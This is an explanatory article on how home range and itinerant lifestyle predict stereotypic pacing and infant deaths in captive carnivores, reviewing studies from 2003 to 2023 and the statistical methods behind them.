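# Natural ranging behaviour and welfare in captivity: carnivores, elephants, cetaceans and emulated humans

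## How welfare in captivity is measured and compared between species

Pacing is rare in captive brown bears but common in captive polar bears, a closely related species. *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes* (Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues, 2016) uses this contrast to introduce a wider difference among the Carnivora, the order of mammals that includes cats, dogs, bears, weasels and seals. Some of these species breed readily in zoos and seldom behave abnormally, while others pace for hours a day or lose many of their young. The paper later lists grizzlies, which are North American brown bears, among the species at risk. Both statements about brown bears could be true if few of them pace but those few pace a great deal.

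One explanation is that a species that roams over a large area in the wild may find any enclosure hard to live in, even with good food and veterinary care. A large brain may add to the difficulty. A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. If engineers could one day build one, the emulated person would live in a virtual world, which might need to be as large as the landscapes in which humans evolved.

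Welfare here means how well an animal feels, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers who compare captive carnivores have relied mainly on repetitive behaviour and the early death of young as signs of poor welfare.

### Stereotypic behaviour

Stereotypic behaviour is repetitive behaviour, such as pacing or swaying, that researchers associate with frustration, attempts to cope or impaired brain function. Its form depends on the kind of animal. Carnivores mostly walk or swim the same path repeatedly, which researchers call route-tracing. Pacing is its most common form. In the records that Kroshko and colleagues collected, 45 of the 50 species with any stereotypic behaviour showed route-tracing, as did 78% of the affected animals. The other forms were rocking, digging or head-rolling on one spot, and oral habits such as sucking and fur-chewing. Hoofed animals seldom pace and instead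 chew bars and roll their tongues. Mellor and Mason (2023), in *Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing*, attribute this to artificial diets that leave the urge to forage without its normal outlet.

The case for treating stereotypic behaviour as a sign of poor welfare depends largely on the situations in which it appears. *Can't stop, won't stop* (Mason and Latham, 2023; first printed in 2004) surveyed studies that had recorded the behaviour alongside other measures of welfare. About 68% of the situations that caused or increased the behaviour also made welfare worse.

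A common explanation for this is that animals have behavioural needs, meaning behaviours they are driven to perform even when their physical needs are met. A well-fed carnivore might still be driven to hunt or move on, and pacing could be how it expresses that drive in a small space. Zoos try to meet such needs with environmental enrichment, meaning additions to captive housing that provide stimulation or an outlet for strongly motivated behaviour.

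Enrichment often reduces stereotypic behaviour without ending it. In the opinion article *Stereotyped behaviors*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) interpret this persistence as a sign of lasting change in the brain circuits that govern habit. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. In *Do housing-induced changes in brain activity cause stereotypic behaviours in laboratory mice*, Kitchenham, MacLellan and colleagues (2024) write that it is uncertain how, or even whether, poor housing alters the brain in ways that cause the behaviour.

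The two accounts make different predictions. If pacing comes from frustration, it should be worst in wide-ranging animals caught as adults, because they have known better conditions. If captivity stunts the developing brain, pacing should be worse in animals born in captivity. Kroshko and colleagues planned to test this but gave up because they could establish the birthplace of only about 15% of their animals.

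### Why an animal that does not pace may still be doing badly

Mason and Latham also compared individuals living in the same conditions and found the reverse pattern. About 60% of accounts linked more stereotypic behaviour with better welfare, and about 20% linked it with worse. The repetition may bring some relief or substitute for behaviour the animal cannot perform. In a poor enclosure, the animals that show the least stereotypic behaviour could therefore be faring worst.

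Mice in barren cages can respond with inactivity instead of stereotypic behaviour. In *Stereotypic behaviour in standard non-enriched cages is an alternative to depression-like responses*, Fureix, Walker and colleagues raised 62 female mice in barren cages and 60 in larger cages with shelters, running wheels and nesting material. The mice in barren cages showed more stereotypic behaviour and also spent more time motionless with their eyes open. Among them, those with less stereotypic behaviour spent more time motionless. The researchers then put each mouse in a cylinder of water, a standard test in which prolonged floating is taken as a sign of helplessness. Mice with more stereotypic behaviour floated less, and those that had spent more time motionless in their cages tended to float more, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance.

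Trevarthen, Davy and colleagues (2025), in *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice*, moved mice between the two kinds of cage. Losing enrichment generally increased this waking stillness, and gaining it generally reduced it. Other researchers have described similar stillness in mink and dogs, both of which are Carnivora. It is still unclear whether this stillness indicates anything like depression, and plenty of inactivity is harmless. *Doing nothing and what it looks like*, a study of fattening cattle, lists relaxation and basking in the sun among the possible meanings of inactivity.

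Comparing species by how much they pace can mislead, because a species whose members go still under stress would appear to be thriving. Mason (1991) pointed out early on, in *Stereotypies and Suffering*, that twice as much pacing does not mean twice as much suffering. Stress hormones are not an easy check either. According to Tatemoto, Broom and Zanella (2022), in *Changes in Stereotypies*, stereotypic animals usually show no rise in cortisol, because their problems are long-term.

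Published observations of captive carnivores favour animals that already pace, often because a zoo wanted to test a remedy, so they give a poor estimate of how many members of a species are affected. Kroshko and colleagues therefore used what they call severity, the share of observation time that stereotypic individuals spend on the behaviour. Animals that never do it are excluded from the calculation.

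### Early deaths of young

Breeding records show the second sign, early death among young born in captivity. Older carnivore studies used captive infant mortality, the share of these young that die within 30 days. *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023) used captive juvenile mortality, the share that die before 366 days of age. Both can reflect stress in the mother, because a stressed mother may neglect her young, fail to nurse them or kill them. Unlike pacing, these measures can detect stress in a species that reacts to it by going still.

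Young animals die for many other reasons, including infection, inbreeding, birth defects and a first-time mother's inexperience. Species also differ in how they reproduce. Some bear helpless young with closed eyes and others bear young that can soon walk, so a high death rate may be normal for a species. Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and Mason (2018), in *Phylogenetic comparative methods*, therefore call it naïve to use raw infant mortality as a measure of welfare. One remedy is to compare death rates in zoos with those in the wild. Zoos lose under 26% of red fox cubs in the first year, compared with 39–76% in the wild, so the zoo rate is good, though it might look alarming by itself. Bandeli and colleagues instead adjusted for the age at which a species' young open their eyes.

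Record-keeping also introduces errors. Kroshko and colleagues unexpectedly found higher infant mortality in heavier species, but could not tell whether the difference was real or whether large infants are just easier for keepers to count. Zoos also sometimes cull surplus young, for reasons unrelated to the mother's state.

### Home range and daily travel distance

The comparison also uses measurements from the wild, such as the annual home range, which is the area an animal uses over a year. Field biologists usually fit the animal with a radio or satellite tag and record its positions over many months. They then draw the smallest polygon without inward-pointing corners that encloses all the positions, or use a statistical model to map the area where the animal spent most of its time, commonly 95%. The polygon is simple, but it includes ground the animal never visited, and one long excursion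 can greatly enlarge it.

Daily travel distance is how far an animal typically moves in a day. Biologists measure it by adding up the straight-line distances between successive recorded positions, or by following the animal or its tracks. Straight lines miss the bends in an animal's path, so a tag that records a position every four hours gives a shorter distance than one that records every ten minutes. Figures from different decades and equipment are therefore only roughly comparable.

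Kroshko and colleagues accepted new field studies only if they lasted at least ten months, covered several seasons and followed adults that people were not feeding. They reduced the results to one median for each species, which loses information because males and females often have ranges of different sizes.

### Why related species are not independent data points

Mellor and colleagues describe three ways to investigate welfare in zoos: changing something and watching the effect, surveying one species across many enclosures, and comparing many species. In a comparison between species, each species is one data point. Ordinary statistics assume that data points are independent, but species are not, because close relatives inherit much of their biology from the same ancestor. Close relatives can also be treated alike in captivity. For example, *Pacing polar bears and stoical sheep* (Clubb and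 Mason, 2004) mentions the "starve days" that zoos impose on some carnivores, which may cluster in related species.

Four invented species in two families show the problem.

| Species | Family | Home range (km²) | Time spent pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 10 | 12% |
| B | First | 30 | 8% |
| C | Second | 200 | 42% |
| D | Second | 220 | 38% |

In an ordinary regression, which fits the best straight line through the four points, home range accounts for 94% of the variation in pacing. Yet within each family, the species with the larger range paces less. The overall pattern comes entirely from the difference between the families, which may also differ in diet, body size or temperament. Relatedness can also hide a relationship that holds within every family.

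A phylogenetic comparative method is a statistical comparison of species that accounts for the resemblance between close relatives. The oldest in wide use, independent contrasts, dates from 1985. It replaces the species with the differences between them, because those differences arose after the species separated. Four species, with A and B in one family and C and D in another, give three contrasts. B's home range is 20 km² larger than A's and its pacing is 4 percentage points lower, and D differs from C by the same amounts. The third contrast, between the family averages, is 190 km² and 30 percentage points.

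Lineages that separated long ago have had more time to drift apart, so the method divides each contrast by the square root of the evolutionary time separating the two lineages. Suppose the species within each family separated two million years ago and the families separated ten million years ago. The divisor is √(2 + 2) = 2 within a family and √(9 + 9), or about 4.2, between the families. Each 9 is the eight million years on that side plus one, added because the ancestors' values are only estimates. The contrasts become (10, −2), (10, −2) and (44.8, 7.1). Two of the three now count against the hypothesis, and the apparent relationship is no longer statistically significant.

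Newer studies mostly use phylogenetic generalised least squares, a form of regression that estimates from the data how much related species resemble each other. This estimate, lambda (λ), runs from 0 to 1. The results match those from independent contrasts when λ is 1, and those from ordinary regression, which ignores relatedness, when λ is 0.

### What about 20 species can show

R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a predictor accounts for. If home range predicts pacing with an R-squared of 0.30, then 30% of the variation in pacing between species is associated with range size and 70% with other things, including measurement error. Adjusted R-squared subtracts a penalty for each predictor in the model, so it can fall slightly below zero when the predictors explain nothing.

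A p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least as strong as the observed one if no relationship existed, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. A two-tailed test counts strong relationships in either direction, while a one-tailed test counts only those in the direction the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value if the result is in that direction. Kroshko and colleagues used one-tailed tests almost throughout, and Bandeli and colleagues used them wherever a hypothesis predicted a direction. This is legitimate if the prediction was made before seeing the results, but a one-tailed p of 0.04 would be 0.08 under the more common two-tailed test.

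Mellor and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 20 species, and the carnivore analyses use about that many. With 20 species, a one-tailed test reaches significance only if R-squared in the sample is about 0.14 or more. The true R-squared has to be near 0.3 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship. A null result from a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence against a modest effect, and effects that do reach significance will tend to look larger than they are. Running many tests also raises the risk of false positives. If 12 independent traits had no effect, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would pass the 0.05 threshold.

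Other differences between species can produce a misleading correlation. Heavier carnivores tend to have larger ranges, and zoos have often kept wide-ranging species in enclosures with little cover. Researchers deal with this by putting range and the other variable into one model to test whether range still predicts pacing among species of similar weight or housing. However, 20 data points contain little information, and each added variable uses up some of it. A single extreme species can also change the slope of the fitted line. Bandeli and colleagues checked for this by removing each species in turn and repeating the analysis whenever a removal shifted the estimate by more than a set amount. They call such species influential, and the polar bear was one of them.

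## Comparing carnivore species by home range

The Carnivora were the first animals in which researchers tested whether a species' way of life in the wild predicts how well it does in captivity. Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason, both then at the University of Oxford, published the result in *Nature* in October 2003. Keepers had long known that some species adapt better than others, and people had offered plenty of reasons, Clubb told Susan Milius of *Science News*. She and Mason compared several of those reasons across many species.

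### How the 2003 study worked

Clubb and Mason compiled three datasets. One contained published observations of stereotypic behaviour in captive carnivores, another contained captive births and early deaths, and the third contained field measurements of each species, such as home range, daily travel distance, hunts per day and hours of activity. Kroshko and colleagues, who later extended all three datasets, report that Clubb and Mason searched 18 journals from 1960 to 1999 for the field measurements. Clubb and Mason then tested whether these measurements predicted the captive data, both with and without a correction for relatedness between species.

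The data on births came from fur farms and the 1988 to 2000 editions of the *International Zoo Yearbook*. For each species, the researchers divided deaths within 30 days of birth by total births at each zoo or farm, then used the median of these ratios as the species' infant mortality rate. Each zoo or farm therefore counted equally, regardless of its number of births.

Reports of the study's size differ. Milius gives about 40 zoos and 300 animals, while Deseret News' *Zoo life especially hard on animals that roam widely* (2003) gives more than 500 zoos and more than 1,000 scientific articles. The smaller figures probably refer to the observations of behaviour, and the larger ones to the breeding records and field studies. By 2007 the data covered some 18,000 births and about 800 observed animals, about 270 of which were stereotypic.

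The number of species also varies between accounts. In their 2004 article, Clubb and Mason report collecting data on stereotypic behaviour and housing from 35 species, and news reports from 2003 give the same number. Kroshko and colleagues count 33 species in the original dataset. The Arctic fox may account for part of the difference, because Milius names it among the 35 while the 2016 species list marks it as new. Two of the 33, the giant panda and the brown hyena, bred too little for infant mortality to be calculated, which left 31 species for that measure.

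Home range and daily travel distance were the only wild traits that predicted how much time stereotypic animals spent on stereotypic behaviour. Kroshko and colleagues describe the home-range result more narrowly, as a risk for species that were both wide-ranging and large-bodied. Infant mortality was higher in species that have large home ranges, travel far each day or are territorial. It was most strongly linked to minimum home range, the smallest annual area that field studies had reported for a species.

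Clubb and Mason checked whether wide-ranging species simply lose many infants wherever they live, and found that infant mortality in captivity did not correlate with infant mortality in the wild or with adult weight. Mason and Clubb (2007) describe the work at greater length in *Natural behavioural biology as a risk factor in carnivore welfare* and reach the same conclusion, that ranging predicted both pacing and infant deaths.

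### Hunting, territory and activity

*Zoo Carnivores Need More Space* (Francisco 2003) reports that the researchers had expected hunting to matter most. This was reasonable, because captive carnivores pace most just before feeding time, and enrichment that makes them work for food often reduces the pacing.

If pacing comes from a frustrated urge to hunt, the species that hunt most in the wild should pace most in zoos. Clubb and Mason compared species by hunts per day, the share of flesh in the diet and the time spent foraging, and none of these predicted pacing or infant deaths. The result is not decisive, because biologists seldom see wild carnivores hunt. Few species therefore have good figures, and only a very large effect would have shown up.

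Pacing was no better explained by the idea that naturally active species suffer most from confinement, or by the idea that territorial species pace because they cannot patrol a boundary. Territorial species did lose more infants in the 2003 data, but that link later disappeared. Earlier writers had disagreed about whether an omnivore's flexible diet would help it adjust to captivity or leave it bored, and there was no support for either idea.

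### Polar bears, brown bears and the call to phase out

Polar bears fared worst in the comparison. Gus, a polar bear at the Central Park Zoo in New York, had become well known in 1994 for swimming figures of eight in his pool for much of the day. He seemed to improve after the zoo changed his surroundings and gave him more to do, according to Scientific American's *Zoo Life Problematic for Peripatetic Carnivores*. Reporters in 2003 contrasted polar bears with brown bears, and the 2016 database has later figures for both species.

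| | Polar bear | Brown bear |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum annual home range (2003) | about 1,200 km² | 0.5 km² |
| Median enclosure (2016 database) | 700 m² | 890 m² |
| Time spent pacing (2003) | 25% | 10% |
| Time spent route-tracing (2016 database) | 30% (26 animals) | 20% (8 animals) |
| Infant mortality within 30 days | 65% | 0% |

The study's best-known claim is that a polar bear's enclosure is about a millionth the size of its range. This is roughly right, but only for the minimum range, which is 1.7 million times the median enclosure in the figures above. Deseret News combined the claim with a range of 31,000 square miles, or about 80,000 km². A millionth of that is 80,000 m², more than a hundred times the median enclosure.

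The choice of measure matters even more for brown bears. Their minimum range of 0.5 km² suggests that they travel little, and Deseret News placed the grizzly among the animals that stay close to home. Kroshko and colleagues used median ranges, which may be why they count the grizzly as wide-ranging. The gap in behaviour between polar and brown bears also narrowed when they counted every form of stereotypic behaviour, with affected polar bears spending 22% of the time on it and affected brown bears 20%. The difference in infant deaths is much harder to dismiss. The polar bear figure comes from 263 births and the brown bear figure from 1,005, and the brown bears' median of zero means that at least half of the places that bred them lost no cubs in the first month.

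Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase out keeping them. By 2007 they were recommending more space, several dens, more day-to-day variety and more control for the animals over their surroundings. The comparison between species tested none of these changes. When Milius asked Clubb whether zoos could design enclosures in which such animals would live well, she said it was possible but could not be determined from the data.

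Marc Bekoff, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Colorado, called the work the most extensive yet on captive carnivores. Michael Hutchins of the American Zoo and Aquarium Association called it simplistic, because it gave no information on individual zoos and might reflect outmoded care. Generally poor care would raise pacing in every species, so it would produce a link with home range only if wide-ranging species had received worse care than others. Their care was worse in at least one respect, because zoos tended to give them less cover.

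### The larger dataset of 2016

Kroshko and colleagues added behavioural studies from 2000 to 2010. About 60 new studies met their standards, bringing the total to more than 1,300 observed animals, about 450 of them stereotypic, in 51 species. Roughly a quarter of the studies described animals already covered by others, often because students had watched the same individuals year after year, so the researchers averaged those records to give each animal a single entry. They also required at least five stereotypic animals per species, which left 23 species and 417 animals. The median share of observation time spent on stereotypic behaviour ranged from under 1% in red and Arctic foxes to about 55% in grey seals.

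They tested 13 wild traits. The table gives one-tailed p-values for the traits that concern ranging, hunting, activity and territory.

| Wild trait | Route-tracing | Infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Home range | 0.002 | 0.056, in the wrong direction |
| Daily travel distance | 0.037 | 0.133 |
| Chase distance | 0.012 | 0.463 |
| Hunts per day | 0.149 | 0.383 |
| Kills per day | 0.129 | 0.336 |
| Distance between kills | 0.283 | 0.248 |
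| Time active | 0.288 | 0.103 |
| Territoriality | 0.390 | 0.136 |

Diet, time spent foraging, conservation status and brain size, which the researchers estimated from cranial volume, predicted neither outcome.

Home range was again the best predictor of route-tracing, regardless of body mass, although large-bodied, wide-ranging species were at the greatest risk. The link remained significant after correcting for the amount of cover in the enclosure (p = 0.012). Home range was more weakly linked to stereotypic behaviour as a whole, and that link was significant only after the correction for cover.

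A strict correction for running 13 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004 (0.05/13). Home range is significant at that threshold, but daily travel distance and chase distance are not.

This was only partly a new test, because 18 of the 23 species had been in the original database and most of their older records went into the new medians. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker support than agreement between separate samples would be.

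### Daily travel and the length of the chase

Species with large home ranges also tend to travel far each day, so either trait could have seemed to predict route-tracing only because it correlates with the other. In a model that included both, home range still predicted route-tracing (p = 0.032) but daily distance did not. The estimate for daily distance also changed sign, so that among species with ranges of similar size, those that travelled further each day tended to do less route-tracing, though this fell just short of significance (p = 0.065).

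If captive carnivores paced because they needed the exercise, daily distance should have predicted pacing better than home range size did. Kroshko and colleagues concluded that something else about a wide-ranging life must matter, and suggested novelty, control and the use of several dens. Novelty might matter because a wide-ranging animal covers only a small part of its annual range in a day and keeps arriving in different places, and control because it moves when food or conditions change. A direct test would need a measure that compares daily with annual travel, and the 2023 study used the DD:AD ratio for this.

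Primates show a different pattern. In a 2013 comparison of zoo primates cited by Kroshko and colleagues, daily travel distance tended to predict route-tracing regardless of home range size. Ranging may provide something different for a monkey than for a polar bear.

Chase distance, or how far a predator typically pursues its prey, was the first hunting measure to predict pacing in a comparison between species. Cheetahs fit the pattern, as they chase prey over long distances and paced for about 25% of observation time. Judging from the published statistics, the test included only five species. Kroshko and colleagues also mention the coyote as a long-distance chaser that should be vulnerable, but their database had no figure for how much time affected coyotes spend on stereotypic behaviour.

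Separating the effects of chase distance and home range required readmitting species with fewer than five stereotypic animals. Chase distance was then a narrowly significant predictor of route-tracing with home range held constant (p = 0.048), while home range narrowly missed significance with chase distance held constant (p = 0.065). The study describes the two effects as apparently independent but advises caution. Its indirect argument for the role of hunting is that body mass and home range together predicted pacing far better than home range alone. Heavier carnivores generally take larger prey and spend more energy on each hunt, so body mass may be a proxy for hunting style.

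Two later projects followed up the idea. In *Abnormal repetitive route-tracing in captive Carnivora*, Mellor, Mendl and colleagues (2017) described a database of 2,337 animals from 57 species that they were using to test hunting style, top speed and the gaits that predators use in a chase. Mellor also examined the relationship between hunting behaviour and route-tracing in her doctoral thesis, *Does natural foraging niche influence captive animal health and welfare?* (2020). Its summary names foraging traits as a definite risk factor for feather damage in parrots and a possible one for weight gain in lemurs, but names none for carnivores, so she probably did not find a strong effect of hunting.

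The timing of pacing is still the best evidence for the hunting hypothesis, but expecting food may itself make an animal restless, whether or not it has any urge to chase something.

### Why the infant deaths did not replicate

The 2016 data included more than 25,000 births in 49 species, and over 8,900 of the infants died within 30 days. None of the ranging measures that had predicted infant mortality in the 2003 study did so again, including minimum home range, which had given the strongest result.

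Kroshko and colleagues could not tell which study was wrong. The first result might have been a false positive that arose by chance, or the second a false negative in which noise hid a real link. Newer data on the same species would have helped to decide, but the *International Zoo Yearbook* had stopped publishing infant deaths in 2000. The researchers asked for newer records from the zoo community's shared database, then called ISIS, but did not obtain them. They therefore used the same births as before for the original 31 species, but added 18 species and updated the wild measurements.

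Some of the added species had very few births, with only six for the walrus and seven for the Australian sea lion, and poor estimates like these can hide a real relationship. But for a given body mass, wide-ranging species tended to lose fewer infants, the opposite of the 2003 finding. This counts against the view that the 2003 result was right and the new test merely lacked power.

Death rates varied significantly among bear species and among species in the dog family, but not among true seals or species in the weasel family. Something must explain the contrast between polar and brown bears, even if range size does not. Bandeli and colleagues later used births from 2010 to 2019 and again found no link between home range and early deaths. The 2003 result therefore looks more like chance or a product of older zoo conditions.

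### San Diego's collections

A 2019 study by researchers at San Diego Zoo and Safari Park avoided some of the bias in published observations by using the two institutions' own collections. It combined direct observation with institutional records for 80 animals of 34 species. Bandeli and colleagues report that it found a trend for wide-ranging species to pace more. These species also produced fewer live young per mated female, and home range accounted for about 25% of the variation in this measure across 15 species.

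With little more than two animals per species, one unusual individual could greatly change a species' figure. The breeding result is more interesting because it points in the same direction as the pacing result and does not depend on which animals researchers chose to watch. But it does not restore support for the 2003 finding on infant mortality, because a species can produce few young and still raise nearly all of them.

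The San Diego researchers also found that animals paced less and bred more when the public had to stay further away, and that infant mortality was lower in larger enclosures. These are also correlations, but they show that differences between enclosures can affect the same outcomes that other researchers have tried to explain by differences between species.

### How much the housing could explain

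The conditions recorded in the 2016 database varied widely. Asiatic black bears had a median enclosure of 10,000 m² and the best possible score for cover, and most had foraging enrichment. The stereotypic ones spent about 4% of the time route-tracing. Sun bears had a median enclosure of 20 m² and a low score for cover, and most had no recorded foraging enrichment. They spent about 25% of the time route-tracing. Natural behaviour may explain some of that difference, but the enclosures very likely explain some of it too.

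Polar bears had the lowest cover score in the database, so home range and cover were partly confounded. A polar bear might pace because it has nowhere to hide from visitors. Correcting for cover helps to address this, but the statistics imply that only 11 species had the necessary data. Many published studies also left out details of housing, so those conditions could not be corrected for.

Among the species with small home ranges, some of the figures for foxes and mink came from fur farms. Farmed animals descend from many generations bred in cages, which may have favoured animals that tolerate confinement. Low pacing in a farmed species could therefore result partly from that breeding history as well as from a small home range. Kroshko and colleagues excluded animals deliberately bred for high or low stereotypic behaviour, but this does not remove the effect of generations in captivity.

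The behavioural observations have a median study date of 1997, which limits how well the results apply to zoos today. Hutchins's complaint about outmoded care was partly justified in 2003 and is more so now. Ward, Hosey and colleagues (2024), in *Enrichment and animal age, not biological variables, predict positive welfare indicators*, found that enrichment and age predicted signs of good welfare in zoo carnivores and that natural biology did not. The biological traits they tested included the number of habitats a species occupies and the range of latitudes where it lives. Neither measures how far an individual roams, so the finding does not contradict the home-range result, but it suggests that daily care may matter more than a species' biology for positive welfare.

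Restricting the analysis to stereotypic animals also ignores how common stereotypy is in each species. If one in ten snow leopards paced and every polar bear did, the method would compare the few pacing leopards with all the polar bears. Kroshko and colleagues defend the measure with evidence from zoo primates, in which the species with the worst-affected individuals also had the highest average across all animals, but nobody has shown the same for carnivores.

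Despite these weaknesses, the link between home range and route-tracing held up better than any other result. It appeared in both databases and survived the available corrections, and the San Diego trend was in the same direction. Bandeli and colleagues later judged the link reliable but never strong, with home range accounting for less than 30% of the variation between species.

### Frustration or impaired development

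Frustration and impaired brain development are both consistent with a correlation between range and pacing, so the correlation alone does not identify the mechanism. Kroshko and colleagues gave reasons for taking each explanation seriously.

Frustration is expected to be worst in animals caught as adults because animals often react more strongly to a poor reward if they have known a better one. Psychologists call this effect negative contrast.

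Captivity may impair development. Animals raised in captivity often have smaller brains than wild-caught members of their species, learn less well and persist longer with actions that no longer achieve anything. A restricted upbringing might harm a species that evolved to grow up in a large, varied landscape more than one that spends its life in a small, familiar area.

Comparing how steeply pacing rises with home range in animals caught as adults and in those born in captivity could separate these explanations. If frustration is the cause, the rise should be steep among animals caught as adults and slight or absent among those born in captivity. If impaired development is the cause, the pattern should be reversed. Comparing only how much the two groups pace would not be enough, because capture, transport and age could all affect pacing.

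Knowing the cause would help zoos decide when to act. If it is frustration, a better enclosure could help an adult bear now. If it is impaired development, the time to act would be the first months of life, and an adult that already paced might keep pacing even in an excellent enclosure. Both mechanisms could also operate together, and either could explain why long chases seem to add to the effect of a large range.

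Most publications did not give an animal's birthplace, so Kroshko and colleagues wrote to the zoos and to the researchers who had done the studies. They received information on rearing history from 88% of the zoos and 67% of the researchers they contacted. Even so, only 12 species had five or more stereotypic animals of known origin.

Knowing that an animal came from the wild would not have been enough to classify it for the comparison either. Animals caught in infancy can grow up much like captive-born ones and become highly stereotypic, so the researchers also needed the age at capture. Hand-rearing can itself affect stereotypic behaviour, so they needed to know whether a keeper or the mother had raised each animal. They had these details for about 40% of the animals whose birthplace they knew, or roughly 6% of the total. They had hoped to run the same test on infant deaths, using each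 mother's birthplace, but that information was part of the ISIS data they failed to obtain.

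## Moving between places: the 2023 reanalysis of carnivores

Carnivores with larger home ranges also tend to be heavier, need more food, live further apart and use more dens over a year. Any of these differences could explain why they pace more in zoos, and each would call for a different kind of enclosure. Bandeli and colleagues tried to find out which of them matters.

They also wanted a stronger predictor than home range. The effect of home range was so weak that researchers disagreed about whether the San Diego study had found it. Miller and Machado (2026) count that study as not finding the effect.

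The new analysis added behavioural studies published from 2011 to 2016, which brought the sample to 456 route-tracing animals of 27 species. It also replaced the old records of infant deaths with newer records of juvenile deaths, covering 13,518 zoo births in 42 species. Many species lacked one or more of the measurements from the wild, so most tests used only about 20 species.

### Twelve candidate explanations

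Bandeli and colleagues took twelve traits from the ecological literature that might be associated with a large home range. Nine were possible causes. Three of these concerned energy: body mass, the metabolic need of one animal, and that of its whole group. Three concerned food: whether the species is a strict carnivore, how much of its diet it hunts, and how much plant growth its habitat produces. The last three, predation on adults, population density and territoriality, tend to be associated with smaller ranges.

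The other three traits were possible consequences of ranging widely: daily travel distance, the volume of the hippocampus (a part of the brain used in navigation), and an itinerant lifestyle, in which an animal lives in one part of a large range for a while and then moves to another.

The researchers first checked whether each trait correlated with home range. They then tested whether it predicted route-tracing, and finally put the trait and home range into one model. If the trait was the true cause, it should still predict route-tracing in that model, and home range should no longer do so. For juvenile deaths, they needed only the first two steps, because home range did not predict those deaths.

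Four traits failed the first check, so the researchers did not test them against route-tracing: group metabolic need, strict carnivory, the share of hunted meat in the diet and hippocampal volume. Chase distance, the only hunting measure that had predicted pacing in 2016, was not among the twelve traits. The study therefore provides no evidence against the idea that pacing comes from a frustrated urge to hunt, although the researchers predict in their discussion that hunting opportunities will not solve the underlying problem.

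### How the ratio works

To measure itinerancy, Bandeli and colleagues used the DD:AD ratio. DD is the daily travel distance. AD is a minimum estimate of the distance a species travels in a year, and they took this to be the circumference of a circle with the same area as the annual home range. A circle of area A has a circumference of 2√(πA), so

DD:AD = DD / (2√(π × home range area)).

Both distances are in kilometres, so the ratio has no units. A low value means that the animal travels a short distance in a day compared with the size of its range.

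The red fox is a sedentary species with a published ratio of 1.17. A range of 4 km² has a circumference of 2√(π × 4), or about 7.1 km, so a fox with a range that size would reach that ratio by travelling 8.3 km a day, more than the length of its boundary. The giant panda's median range of 7.6 km² has a circumference of about 9.8 km, so its published ratio of 0.04 implies that it travels only about 400 m a day.

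Dividing 1 by the ratio gives the number of days an animal needs to travel a distance equal to the circumference.

| Species | DD:AD | Days to travel the circumference |
|---|---|---|
| Red fox | 1.17 | 0.9 |
| Coyote | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| American mink | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Wolf | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| Giant panda | 0.04 | 25 |

The paper's text gives the circumference of the panda's range as 2.83 km. This must be an error, because a circle has the shortest boundary of any shape with a given area, and a circle of 7.6 km² has a circumference of 9.8 km. *Population genetics reveals high connectivity of giant panda populations* cites earlier estimates of 1 to 3 km for the diameter of panda ranges in China's Wolong reserve, and 2.83 km is too short even for the smallest of these, since a circle 1 km across has a circumference of 3.1 km.

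The slip probably does not affect the ratio, which is calculated from home range and daily distance, according to the notes to the published dataset, *Data and code for: The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora* (2023). If the researchers had divided by 2.83 km by mistake, the correct ratio would be about 0.01, and the panda would be even more itinerant than they reported. The error could not have changed the main results either, because neither of the regressions that tested the ratio included the panda.

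The home range itself is a larger source of uncertainty. According to *Human impact overrides bioclimatic drivers of red fox home range size globally*, the predicted range of a red fox is 10.83 km² where people are scarcest and 0.75 km² where they are most crowded. A fox travelling 8.3 km a day would have a ratio of 0.7 in the first place and 2.7 in the second. The real difference may be smaller, since a fox with a small range may also travel less, but a single value for the species cannot show it.

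### What predicted route-tracing

Home range alone accounted for 18% of the variation in route-tracing across 23 species (p = 0.01). The table gives the results for the other eight traits, first alone and then with home range in the same model. Most p-values are one-tailed, and R-squared is adjusted.

| Wild trait | Species | R-squared alone | p alone | p with home range in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
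| DD:AD ratio | 19 | 0.63 | below 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Predation on adults | 18 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Individual metabolic need | 22 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Habitat productivity | 24 | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Body mass | 24 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Population density | 17 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Daily travel distance | 19 | −0.05 | 0.39 | – |
| Territoriality | too few non-territorial species | – | – | – |

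Metabolic need, body mass and population density no longer predicted route-tracing once home range was in the model, so their apparent effects came from their correlation with range. Predation and the ratio still predicted it. Species that other animals prey on tend to cover more of their range each day, so these two predictors are correlated. When both were in one model, the ratio still predicted route-tracing (p = 0.01) but predation did not (p = 0.94). However, that model fitted three predictors to only 13 species.

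The ratio's result is strong enough to remain significant after a correction for testing many traits. It also remained significant after the removal of any one species, although the size of the effect changed. The ratio accounted for 44% of the variation without the polar bear, 69% without the Eurasian lynx, and 53% without either. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the test without the polar bear, but an R-squared of 0.44 in 18 species corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001, which is still significant.

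The figure for polar bears is not very stable. Polar bears that route-traced did so in a median of 52% of observations in the 2023 data, compared with 30% in the 2016 database, even though only a few years of additional studies separate the two.

The jump from 18% to 63% also overstates the improvement. The two figures come from different sets of species, because the ratio can only be calculated for species with data on daily travel. And when the researchers added home range to the model containing the ratio, adjusted R-squared fell from 0.63 to 0.42 in the same number of species. Adding a predictor would not cause such a drop in an ordinary regression. It probably happened because the two models adjusted differently for relatedness between species (λ was 0 in the first and 0.30 in the second), which makes their R-squared values hard to compare. The ratio predicts route-tracing better than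 home range does, but how much better is uncertain.

### The weaker result for juvenile deaths

Of the eight correlates of home range, only the DD:AD ratio predicted juvenile deaths, with more deaths in more itinerant species (22 species, R-squared 0.13, p = 0.03). After adjustment for the age at which young open their eyes, the ratio accounted for 28% of the remaining variation (p = 0.01).

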